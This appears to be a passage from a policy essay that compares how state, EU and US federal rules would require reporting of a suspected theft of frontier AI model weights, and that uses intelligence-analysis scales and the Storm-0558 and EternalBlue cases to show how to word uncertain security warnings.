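Arnold and Llerena also propose ways to limit the burden of reporting. If a fast report would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the incident was over, or earlier if officials asked for it. They would apply light duties to a wide range of events and require the more onerous disclosures only for narrow categories.

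In the example, if the first government report had to be a full forensic account costing $10 million instead of $0.5 million, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to 10%, and a developer with a 5% suspicion on day 1 would be right not to send it. A law that requires a lot of detail in the first report therefore needs a stricter trigger. The states require very little detail. A report to Illinois must give a date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

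There are still reasonable arguments for narrow triggers. Without a limit, "unauthorised access" includes an employee opening the wrong folder, and the July version of SB 53 covered the weights of old and harmless models along with dangerous ones. A death is also easier to establish than an intruder's access to a file. Reports identifying developers with poor logs would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the office holding them would become a target. A state emergency agency can also do little about foreign spies. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the resources and expertise for national security matters and that the federal government will often have to lead.

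Those are good reasons to limit a reporting duty to dangerous models and serious intrusions, or to send the reports to a federal agency, but they don't justify waiting until someone is injured to require a report. New York's original wording would have excluded the employee who opened the wrong folder, because his mistake does not increase the risk of critical harm, but it would still have covered a spy who copied the weights and kept quiet.

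Routine reviews are unlikely to remove the condition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to its law in annual reports starting in 2028, and the Illinois agency can do the same from 2029. Both will rely on the incidents that developers reported, which may not include any silent thefts.

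### Five days under the EU Code

Under Measure 9.3, developers that have signed the Code must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The Code defines exfiltration broadly enough to include an unauthorised person gaining access to weights in secure storage, even if no copy leaves the company.

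The five days begin when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The measure also covers a developer that can only "suspect with reasonable likelihood", but as drafted, the suspicion concerns a causal relationship between the model and the breach. That wording fits a case in which hackers are known to have robbed a bank and a developer suspects that they used its model. It fits a suspected theft less well, because there the developer knows which model is at stake but not whether it was stolen.

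Read literally, then, the phrase does not cover doubt about whether a theft happened, and a developer could wait until it was aware of a theft. The AI Office could answer that when the breach is the theft of a model, the breach and the model's involvement are the same fact, so a reasonable suspicion of one is also a reasonable suspicion of the other. That reading serves the measure's purpose better, but it goes beyond the literal wording, and a company that preferred to stay quiet would have a respectable argument.

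The broad definition of exfiltration makes this problem smaller. The developer has to establish only that the intruder got access to the weights, not that a copy left its network, which is the hardest thing to find out when the logs are missing. In the example, even access is still uncertain on day 1. The AI Office could remove most of the remaining doubt with a sentence of guidance confirming that reasonable suspicion of access is enough.

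Other parts of the Code suit an investigation that may never finish. Signatories accept that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They also accept that relevant records may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident, so they commit to keeping track of such information beforehand. After the first report, they send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. In a case like the example, where nobody may ever learn what happened, the developer and the AI Office would eventually have to agree to call the incident resolved.

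The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or ordering a model's recall. A developer may decline to sign the Code and comply in some other way. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a developer outside the Code could argue that a theft with no known harm is not a serious incident.

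### The two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act copies the states' definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word but drops the requirement that someone be injured. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is enough, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. Dropping the injury requirement also makes the 24-hour rule useful. A developer that discovered the theft of a model able to help with a biological weapon might have to notify a law enforcement agency within that time. However, "discovers" probably requires more than a suspicion, and the developer could dispute whether the risk was imminent.

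A legal requirement that starts at reasonable belief will apply earlier if it covers access to the weights than if it covers only theft. On day 1, the team estimates a 5% probability that someone copied the weights. The probability that the intruder at least opened one of the files must be higher, because copying a file requires reading it, and some intruders read files without copying them.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers more events, including unauthorised access to weights, theft, and attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a "credible prospect" of success. The wording leaves it unclear whether the credible-prospect test applies only to attempts. The bill separately lists "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated" as reportable. A loose reading could include even the missing logs on day 2. A court would probably expect stronger evidence, such as the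 abnormal traffic on day 4, but the developer would not have to conclude that the theft took place.

Another clause extends the duty to near misses. A developer must report if one of the listed incidents was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. The bill gives a user's lack of intent as one such reason. If the intruder in the example could have taken the weights but only wanted computing power to resell, the developer would probably still have to report it. A day 1 report would then be correct whether or not anyone stole the weights, because it would describe an intrusion that did happen, so the developer would have much less reason to fear sending a false alarm.

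The bill also makes it safer for developers to report early. A developer includes only what it knows at the time and adds to it later, and the Commerce Department must design the reporting system to handle incomplete facts. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government may use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can prove the case from other sources. The drawback is that if a report reveals that a company was careless with dangerous weights, officials cannot use the report to penalise it. That seems worth accepting in order to hear about the intrusion in its first week. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section has no comparable protection.

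Moran's seven-day limit is harder to defend. Suppose the government report's benefit starts at $100 million and, like that of the limited notice, falls by $10 million with each day of delay. A report sent on the last permitted day would keep $70 million of its benefit under the FRONTIER Act, $50 million under the EU Code and $30 million under Moran's bill. A report sent on the last of California's 15 days would have no benefit left, even if SB 53 applied. Moran's bill lets the Secretary of Commerce set a shorter period and requires faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. But a developer that is unsure whether anyone has its weights may also be unsure whether it faces such a risk.

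Both bills would penalize developers for failing to report, by up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and up to $2 million a day under Moran's bill. A developer that hid a reportable intrusion for a month could owe about $30 million under the first or $60 million under the second. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, and California's is $1 million per violation.

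The FRONTIER Act could also fill the gap in New York's law, if Congress left that law in place. New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule as compliance with its own. A developer that chose to comply this way would have to send New York copies of its federal incident reports, which would include thefts that had hurt nobody.

### The example under each text

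In the example, the date of the report depends mostly on whether reaching the storage system counts as access to the weights stored there. If it does, the reporting period starts on day 1. If the intruder must have read or copied the files, the assumption in the table is that the developer could reasonably believe this on day 4, when it finds the abnormal traffic, and becomes "aware" under the EU Code on day 6.

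| Text | Report due if reaching the storage is enough | Report due if the intruder must have read or copied the files |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | None | None |
| EU Code | Day 6 | Day 11 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Day 8 | Day 11 |
| FRONTIER Act | Day 4 | Day 7 |

Under Moran's bill, the developer would probably have to report by day 8 on either reading, because the login could count as a credible attempt or a near miss. The other dates in the last column are less certain because, as under the CIRCIA proposal, a developer that suspects an innocent cause or lacks traffic records might not have a reasonable belief.

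The dates in the middle column do not depend on those records, because the developer knows about the stolen login from the first day. Congress could get the same result by adding a few words to the FRONTIER Act, so that the trigger became unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights "or to a system that stores them". The developer would then report an intrusion it had already confirmed, as it would under the EU's NIS2 directive, and officials could help find out what the intruder took. The amendment would lead to more reports of harmless intrusions, but only from companies that hold frontier models.

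### Public authorities hear first, and perhaps alone

Each of the six texts requires a developer to report only to the government. None requires a limited notice to defenders or a public notice, although the states and the FRONTIER Act provide for annual summaries with the companies' names removed.

The authorities have no duty to pass the warning on to defenders, so the company whose software the model is best at attacking might not hear about the theft at all. New York's office may send a report to other government bodies. California and Illinois may send theirs to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive them. Moran's bill allows sharing within the federal government, including with intelligence agencies.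 It also requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, including the Speaker of the House, within 48 hours of a report that describes an imminent or ongoing risk.

Moran's bill comes close to allowing a warning. Its limits on using reports against the developer do not stop an agency from using the information to prevent a risk to public safety. An official could reasonably read that as permission to warn a vendor. But the bill also protects the information from disclosure, so a cautious official might decide that the warning was forbidden. Arnold and Llerena would resolve this by giving the government clear authority to share information with vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public.

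An agency could warn vendors without naming the company, which would cost the developer less but take longer. In the example, a limited notice is worth sending from day 2. If the developer used its full 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act and the agency took another week to decide, vendors would be warned on day 11. If the theft was real, that nine-day delay would have cost $90 million of the $200 million that the notice could have saved.

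The developer could avoid that delay by calling the vendors itself, which none of the reporting provisions forbids. The provisions also don't specify what should happen if the agency wants to trace the stolen copy and asks the developer to keep quiet. HIPAA at least requires officials to request a long delay in writing.

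## Intelligence estimates: stating likelihood and confidence separately

A vendor told of a suspected theft will want to know how sure the developer is. Intelligence agencies regularly answer this kind of question, because much of what they write about is secret and they can rarely confirm it. American and British agencies use a fixed set of words for how probable something is, and they rate the quality of the evidence separately. A developer could usefully rate the two separately as well, but it shouldn't rely on words alone to express probability, because readers often misunderstand them.

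### A phrase that meant anything from 20% to 80%

In March 1951 American intelligence officials concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union and its satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

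Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the wording but not on how probable an attack was.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied words to odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and they wanted to ban phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", which suggest odds without committing the writer to any. Some colleagues objected that the chart gave language a bogus precision, and Kent never got it adopted as a standard glossary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion survey by Wark, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

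A developer's response team could agree on a phrase like "we cannot rule out theft" while its members disagree about how likely theft is, because the phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as 60%. The team can check for this by having each member write down a probability before anyone drafts the sentence.

### The American and British scales

ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, now gives them a scale much like Kent's in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, grew out of a scale that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version.

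| ICD 203 term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

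The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, and its "realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to ban. The two scales also label the example incident differently. On day 4 the team puts the probability of theft at 39%, which an American analyst would call "unlikely". On the British scale it falls in a gap, but since the ranges are approximate, a British analyst would probably round it up to a "realistic possibility".

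Other organisations use different ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them. "Likely" starts at 66% for both the European Food Safety Authority and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and at 60% for NATO. A developer that warned vendors in several countries could not assume that they would all interpret "likely" the same way.

### Why confidence gets its own sentence

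Likelihood is the probability that the theft happened, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that estimate is. A weather forecaster can have high confidence in a 39% chance of rain if it rained on 39% of thousands of similar days. The developer in the example also estimates 39%, but with low confidence, because the estimate is based on a guessed starting probability and incomplete logs.

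ICD 203 tells analysts to base confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic. It forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. An analyst who writes "we have low confidence that the weights were stolen" may mean that the evidence is poor, but many readers would think the weights are probably safe.

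A 2019 research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, traces the rule to confusion that began with the failed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly, and the 2007 version of ICD 203 told analysts to state their confidence but did not define it. Agencies settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 an official ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in some of the most important reports. The 2015 directive extended this requirement to every agency, but the paper found that the confusion continued and that most reports seemed to default to "moderate".

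The paper also makes a harder objection, that the two judgments are not really independent. It gives the example of an analyst who thinks that one country will "almost certainly" invade another but has low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because such poor evidence can't justify near certainty. In the example incident, the missing logs affect both judgments. Their absence raises the likelihood of theft, since a thief might have deleted them, and lowers confidence, since they would have shown what happened.

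This overlap can lead a reader to count the same doubt twice. A probability of 39% already accounts for the poor evidence. If the records were complete, the team's estimate would probably be close to 0% or 100%. A vendor that sees "39%, low confidence" and lowers the probability to 20% has made a mistake, because under the cost-loss rule the expected benefit of acting depends only on the probability. Confidence matters when deciding whether to look for more evidence. When confidence is low, new evidence could move the estimate a long way, so a quick check is more useful and the recipient should expect the next update to change the estimate.

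The British system makes confidence ratings more useful by requiring analysts to explain them. Analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They then briefly state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. A vendor learns very little from "low confidence" alone, but can see what the developer doesn't know from "low confidence, because 30 hours of storage logs are missing".

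### Grading each piece of evidence

Intelligence officers also grade the individual reports that go into an estimate. Under the Admiralty code, a letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source nobody can judge. A number rates the information. In Kent's list, 1 means confirmed by other sources, 2 probably true, 3 possibly true, 4 doubtful, 5 probably false and 6 impossible to judge. An implausible story from a usually trustworthy informant might get B4.

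The code would help a developer separate an observation from the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose that two well-tested network monitors both recorded the traffic surge on day 4. The claim that enough data left to hold the weights could get A1. The claim that the weights themselves left would get A3 at best, even though it comes from the same monitors, because encryption hides the contents. If an anonymous account later offered the weights for sale online without a sample, the offer would start at F6.

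The code has no grade for missing evidence, so it can't be used to rate the gap in the logs. It also rates each report separately. If one faulty update caused several of the traces, they could all get good grades without showing that a theft took place. The grades would suit an appendix for the agency that receives the government report, but most vendors would need them explained first.

### What readers think the words mean

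In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each writer meant. Some saw only the words, some could click a link to the official table, some could hover over the word to see its official range, and some saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

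The researchers scored how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) thought this was too harsh because it penalized readers for being more precise than the official range. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75%, for example, scored only 60% against the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the same data without that penalty.

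| What readers saw | Overlap, original score | Overlap, rescored | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The scores are higher under the second method, but the order is much the same. Putting the range next to the word helps a lot, while a table that readers have to look up helps only a little, partly because 53% of those who had the link never clicked it. Readers understood "unlikely" worst, and that is the word ICD 203 assigns to the example on day 4.

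Research on climate reports found similar results, with worse scores. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the IPCC's reports. According to Wintle and colleagues' summary, overlap was 18.5% when readers had a link to the table and 33.6% when the range was in the text. The IPCC's ranges are also harder to follow because some include others. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything the IPCC calls "very likely".

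Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland published in 2025, asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters what "likely" meant in their own warnings. Ten put it at 50% or less, and one thought it meant 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One possible reason is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone who knows what avalanches do. A security chief who has never seen a credible sign of weight theft before might call 14% "likely" for the same reason.

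Some recipients may also use a language model to sort or summarise incoming warnings. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models converted words for likelihood into numbers much as people do, except that a model's own beliefs about the statement distorted the result. A model that rated weight theft as improbable might therefore understate a warning that gave the likelihood only in words.

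Adding numbers clearly helps readers understand what the writer meant. In another of Mandel and Irwin's experiments, with 1,202 people and NATO's scale, readers who saw numerical ranges, with or without words, did better than those who saw only words. But Mandel and Irwin are wary of putting the range in brackets after the word. In "likely (55–80%)", the range is the standard definition of "likely", and a reader could easily mistake it for the analyst's own estimate, which might be 75–85%. They suggest dropping the words and giving the analyst's own range.

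None of these experiments tested whether readers made better decisions. The road-salting experiment suggests that a low probability should also come with advice.

### "Unlikely" is a poor word for a warning

The table shows how the two scales would describe each day of the example and which notice first becomes worth sending that day under the cost-loss rule.

| Day | Estimate | ICD 203 | UK | Notice first justified |
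|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Almost no chance or very unlikely | Remote chance | Government report |
| 2 | 14% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Limited notice |
| 4 | 39% | Unlikely | Unlikely or realistic possibility | None |
| 6 | 76% | Likely | Likely | Public notice |

A limited notice is justified once the probability of theft reaches 10%. At 39%, the case for sending one is very strong, yet a US intelligence analyst would have to call the theft "unlikely". That word is accurate, because the theft probably didn't happen, but a busy reader will take it as advice not to send the notice.

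Wintle and colleagues' participants took "unlikely" to mean 29% on average when they saw it in an intelligence report, and 22% when they saw it on its own. For example, a hospital that should take its systems offline once the probability reaches 25% should act at 39%, but its staff will leave everything running if they read "unlikely" as 22%.

The word also draws readers' attention to the chance that the event won't happen. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group gave the two phrases the same numerical probability. Kent had also warned, in a footnote, that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would probably convey a much more negative attitude than the writer intended, and his solution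 was to use a few more words.

A more alarming phrase would be no better. "A serious risk of theft" would get attention, but it would be as ambiguous as the 1951 wording, and recipients would feel misled if they later learned that the developer had thought theft less likely than not.

### A poor notice and a better one

Suppose that it is the evening of day 4. The cloud provider that received the data wants a court order before it names the account holder, and expects to answer on day 9, so the developer has decided to warn vendors now. A poor limited notice might read:

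> We are investigating a security incident. We assess with low confidence that theft of model weights is unlikely. We have no evidence that anyone has misused our models. As a precaution, we encourage you to stay alert, and we will share updates as appropriate.

The second sentence can mean two opposite things. A vendor could conclude that theft is unlikely, or that the developer has little faith in the claim that it is unlikely. The third sentence is true but worthless, because the developer could not see a thief using a stolen copy. "Remain vigilant" doesn't tell anyone what to do on Monday morning. A better notice might read:

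> We are sending this confidential warning about a suspected theft on the evening of day 4 and will update it by the evening of day 6, even if we have learned nothing new. On day 1 someone used a stolen credential to reach the system that stores the weights of one of our AI models. Thirty hours of that system's logs are missing, and during those hours enough data to contain the weights left our network for an outside cloud provider. We think there are about four chances in ten that someone copied the weights, though under other reasonable assumptions the figure could be as low as one in ten or as high as three in four. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we would normally use the missing logs to settle the question, and because a faulty software update may have caused both the gap and the traffic, which we have not confirmed. In our tests, this model found and exploited unknown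 flaws in widely used software, and anyone with a copy could run it without our safeguards. This warning is more likely than not a false alarm, but searching your code now is worthwhile if the search would cost less than four-tenths of the loss it could prevent. We have asked the cloud provider whose account received the data and expect an answer on day 9. If the account is ours, we will probably withdraw this warning. If it is a stranger's, we will treat the theft as almost certain and tell you the same day.

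The estimate is in tenths because "39%" looks like a measurement. A Canadian intelligence unit also used tenths in its reports from 2004 to 2011, writing "very unlikely (1/10)", for example. According to Wintle and colleagues, staff at first feared that numbers would look scientific, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgments.

The range comes from starting the calculation at 1% or 20% instead of 5%. It covers parts of four of the seven ICD 203 bands, so no single likelihood term fits. But a range can make evidence seem even less certain than it is, as adding a margin of error did in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a pair of randomised trials about the results of a health study. Telling readers in plain language how sure they could be did help, though most still misjudged the certainty. Security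 teams can probably handle a range, and a vendor whose search is worthwhile even at one in ten doesn't need to know which end is right. A public notice might work better with a single figure and a plain sentence saying that the evidence is poor.

The final paragraph of the notice names the evidence that would change the judgment, as ICD 203 and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) both recommend. It is also the most sensitive part, because if the notice leaked, the intruder would learn that investigators were closing in on the account and could move the copy. The developer could write "records held by another company" instead of "the cloud provider" and lose little.

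Recipients also have to believe that the notice is real. After a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, some victims ignored the company's messages because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon, one of the victims, suspected that an email asking him to change his password was fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A developer could phone each vendor's security chief first and send the written notice afterwards.

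### How a hypothesis about Microsoft's key became a fact

The same break-in shows what can happen when a company publishes a hypothesis and then doesn't revisit it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel, describes how Storm-0558, a group that investigators link to China, read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group got in by forging login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

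A thief can copy a signing key, just as with model weights, and leave the original in place. But Microsoft knew that someone had stolen this key, because the forged tokens carried its signature. It didn't know how the theft happened, so it drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider took the key when Microsoft created it and that an adversary used a quantum computer.

*Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published on 6 September 2023, gave Microsoft's explanation of how Storm-0558 got the signing key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump. A software error let the key into the dump. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's hacked account. Microsoft said that it had not kept logs long enough to have a record of the theft,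 but that this sequence of events was "the most probable mechanism". It also said that its technical investigation had concluded.

Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November and said it had not decided whether to update the post. On 5 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, it promised a correction, which it published on 12 March, more than six months after the original post. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had exposed the key and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account. But when the Board finished its review that month, nobody had established how the theft happened.

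The September post put its hedge in the wrong place. It applied "most probable" to the last step, in which the group took the key, but presented the earlier steps, including the key's presence in the dump, as findings. An account that depends on several uncertain steps is less certain than any one of them. If four steps each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the whole account has a 41% chance.

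"Most probable" also ranks a hypothesis without giving its probability. With 46 hypotheses, the most probable one could have only a 10% chance of being true. Many readers missed even this hedge. The next day, Paganini's (2023) *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump* reported the theory as fact in its headline, as did ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks*.

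Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", since they didn't change who was affected or what customers should do. The Board disagreed. Customers who believed the post thought Microsoft had found the hole and closed it. If nobody knew how the thief got in, the hole might still be open, and customers needed to know that to judge how much to trust Microsoft's cloud.

Waiting until the cause was certain would not have been a good alternative. According to the Board, Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details. But sharing an early theory can waste effort. On Microsoft's initial advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrongly suspected that the group was stealing tokens from phones and other devices, and it spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Two days was a reasonable amount of time to spend on a lead that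 might have been right, as long as the agency knew it was only a lead.

The Board recommended that cloud providers tell the government about any suspected attack by a foreign state, say what they don't know as well as what they do, and promptly correct significant errors. Prompt correction is hard without a deadline. A correction is embarrassing and lawyers will want to review it, so a company always has a reason to wait for the investigation to progress further. Microsoft declined to explain to the Board how it was deciding about the update, citing legal privilege.

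The correction would have been routine if Microsoft had written that the crash dump was its leading hypothesis, that it had not found a dump containing the key, and that it would confirm, revise or withdraw the account by 6 October. Customers would have known that the matter was still open, and a missed date would have been obvious. Instead, Microsoft wrote in its September post that the investigation was over, which gave customers no reason to check back.

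The developer in the example faces the same temptation on day 2, when it would be comforting to blame the missing logs on the faulty software update. If the developer tells vendors that the update caused the gap, some will put off searching their code and may not hear otherwise until someone decides to issue a correction. Those vendors will hear about the abnormal traffic on the day the team finds it if the developer instead calls the update an unconfirmed explanation and promises to review that explanation by day 4.

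## The NSA's warning to Microsoft about its lost exploits, 2016 to 2017

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, once faced a decision much like the developer's. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The NSA still had the originals and did not know how many other tools the group had copied. The most dangerous turned out to be EternalBlue, an exploit (a program that breaks into computers through a software flaw). The flaw it used was in every supported version of Windows.

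Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue if the NSA described it, but the NSA would then lose the exploit. According to press reports, the agency warned Microsoft, and the fix came out a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The NSA would not comment on the group in 2017, so the account of the warning comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Date | Event | What the NSA could have known | Basis |
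|---|---|---|---|
| About 2013 | An NSA operative leaves hacking tools on a remote computer | Outsiders may have found those tools | Anonymous sources |
| 13 August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish a sample of tools and offer more at auction | Someone has genuine NSA tools, perhaps including Windows exploits | Public |
| 8 January 2017 | The group lists Windows tools for sale | The group very probably has the Windows exploits | Public |
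| 12 January 2017 | The group publishes nearly 60 Windows tools | It has working files as well as names | Public |
| Unknown | The NSA warns Microsoft | | Anonymous officials |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the fix, MS17-010 | Anyone who delays the update is still exposed | Public |
| 14 April 2017 | The group publishes EternalBlue | Anyone can now use it | Public |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins | Attackers are using it on unpatched computers | Public |
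| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins | Many computers are still unpatched | Public |

### Three years of watching for misuse

The earliest step in the table comes from Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016). People with direct knowledge of the investigation said that an employee or contractor had left the tools exposed during an operation and admitted it soon afterwards. The NSA did not tell Cisco, Fortinet and other companies whose products the tools attacked. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools. The sensors found no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so the agency felt no obligation to warn the companies immediately, according to two of the sources.

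The lack of detections was weak evidence that the tools were safe. Suppose the NSA thought there was a 50% chance that someone had found the tools, and a 30% chance that a finder would have used them where its sensors could detect it. Detecting nothing would lower the probability that someone had found them only to 41%. When the Shadow Brokers published the tools in August 2016, the companies had to write fixes for flaws that attackers could already read about.

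EternalBlue may never have been on that computer. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2017, reports that the group also had presentations and manuals, so it was unlikely to have just found tools left on the internet. Fifteen months after the first release, investigators still did not know whether they were looking for a hacker, an insider or both.

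### From a sample to a list

NSA staff could see at once that the August sample was genuine. The sample did not show that the Shadow Brokers had the Windows exploits, but the agency had reason to worry that they did. The group turned out to have three complete tool kits, for firewalls, Windows and Linux. In 2016 the FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had taken home a huge collection that included much of what the group had. Officials did not believe he had deliberately given it to the group.

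The January sale list was much stronger evidence. Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Offers Database of Windows Exploits for Sale* (2017) reports that Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, noticed a possible exploit for SMB, the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network, and thought the price was too high for a flaw that Microsoft already knew about. Williams was guessing from the list, but the NSA could compare it with its own inventory. As emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) points out, the files published in April matched the January list down to the version numbers.

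Four days later, the group released nearly 60 older Windows tools, apparently to convince buyers that the rest were real, according to Dark Reading's *Shadow Brokers Calls It Quits After Failing to Get Buyers* (2017). A thief could conceivably have had the list without the files, but after this release the NSA could have had little doubt that the group had both.

The government also published a warning that month. CISA's *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017), an archived notice from the government's US-CERT team, responded to reports of a "potential" SMB flaw. It advised users to consider disabling SMBv1, the oldest version, and blocking SMB traffic at the edge of their networks, but to weigh the benefits against the disruption, because this could cut off access to shared files. TechTarget's *US CERT reminds users that Windows SMB v1 needs to die* noted that nobody had yet publicly confirmed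 that the exploit existed. Organisations that disabled SMBv1 were protected from EternalBlue two months before a fix, and the notice revealed nothing about what the NSA had lost.

### When the NSA warned Microsoft

The Washington Post reported the private warning on 16 May 2017, four days after WannaCry began. According to Goodin's summary in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, NSA officials told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, and the warning led to the March patch. The date of the warning is not public.

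Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the NSA had warned Microsoft by mid-February 2017. That month Microsoft postponed all of its monthly security updates, citing a "last-minute issue". Several security experts quoted by Computerworld theorized that it needed the time to finish fixing the flaws that the NSA's exploits used. Microsoft also credited nobody with reporting the six SMB flaws that MS17-010 fixed, which is very unusual. But Chris Goettl of the patching company Ivanti thought it unrealistic that Microsoft would have put all its engineers on SMB.

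Microsoft appeared to deny that the NSA had warned it. On 14 April it said that nobody except reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers", according to Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017). This statement could be literally true if the NSA had described the flaw to Microsoft without mentioning the theft. Emptywheel saw "some wiggle room" in the statement and then took the March patch as a sign that the NSA had warned Microsoft.

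### The price of giving up an exploit

A false alarm would have lost the NSA a working exploit, because Microsoft would have fixed the flaw even if nobody had stolen the exploit. If the theft was real, the exploit was already losing its value, since the thief could publish it at any time. The cost-loss rule's threshold, C/L, assumes that C, the cost of warning, is the same in both cases, so it would have made the NSA too reluctant to warn.

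Suppose EternalBlue was worth $400 million to the NSA if it was still secret, but only $40 million if someone had stolen it. Suppose also that a warning would avert $500 million of damage from a real theft. (All three figures are invented.) The simple rule gives a threshold of 400/500, or 80%. With separate costs, a false alarm loses $400 million and a correct warning gains $460 million, so the NSA should warn when:

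p > 400/(400 + 460), or about 47%

At that threshold, the agency could perhaps have defended waiting in August 2016, but not after the January list. If the exploit was worth only $100 million while secret and $10 million once stolen, the threshold falls to 17%, and the August sample might have been enough to justify a warning.

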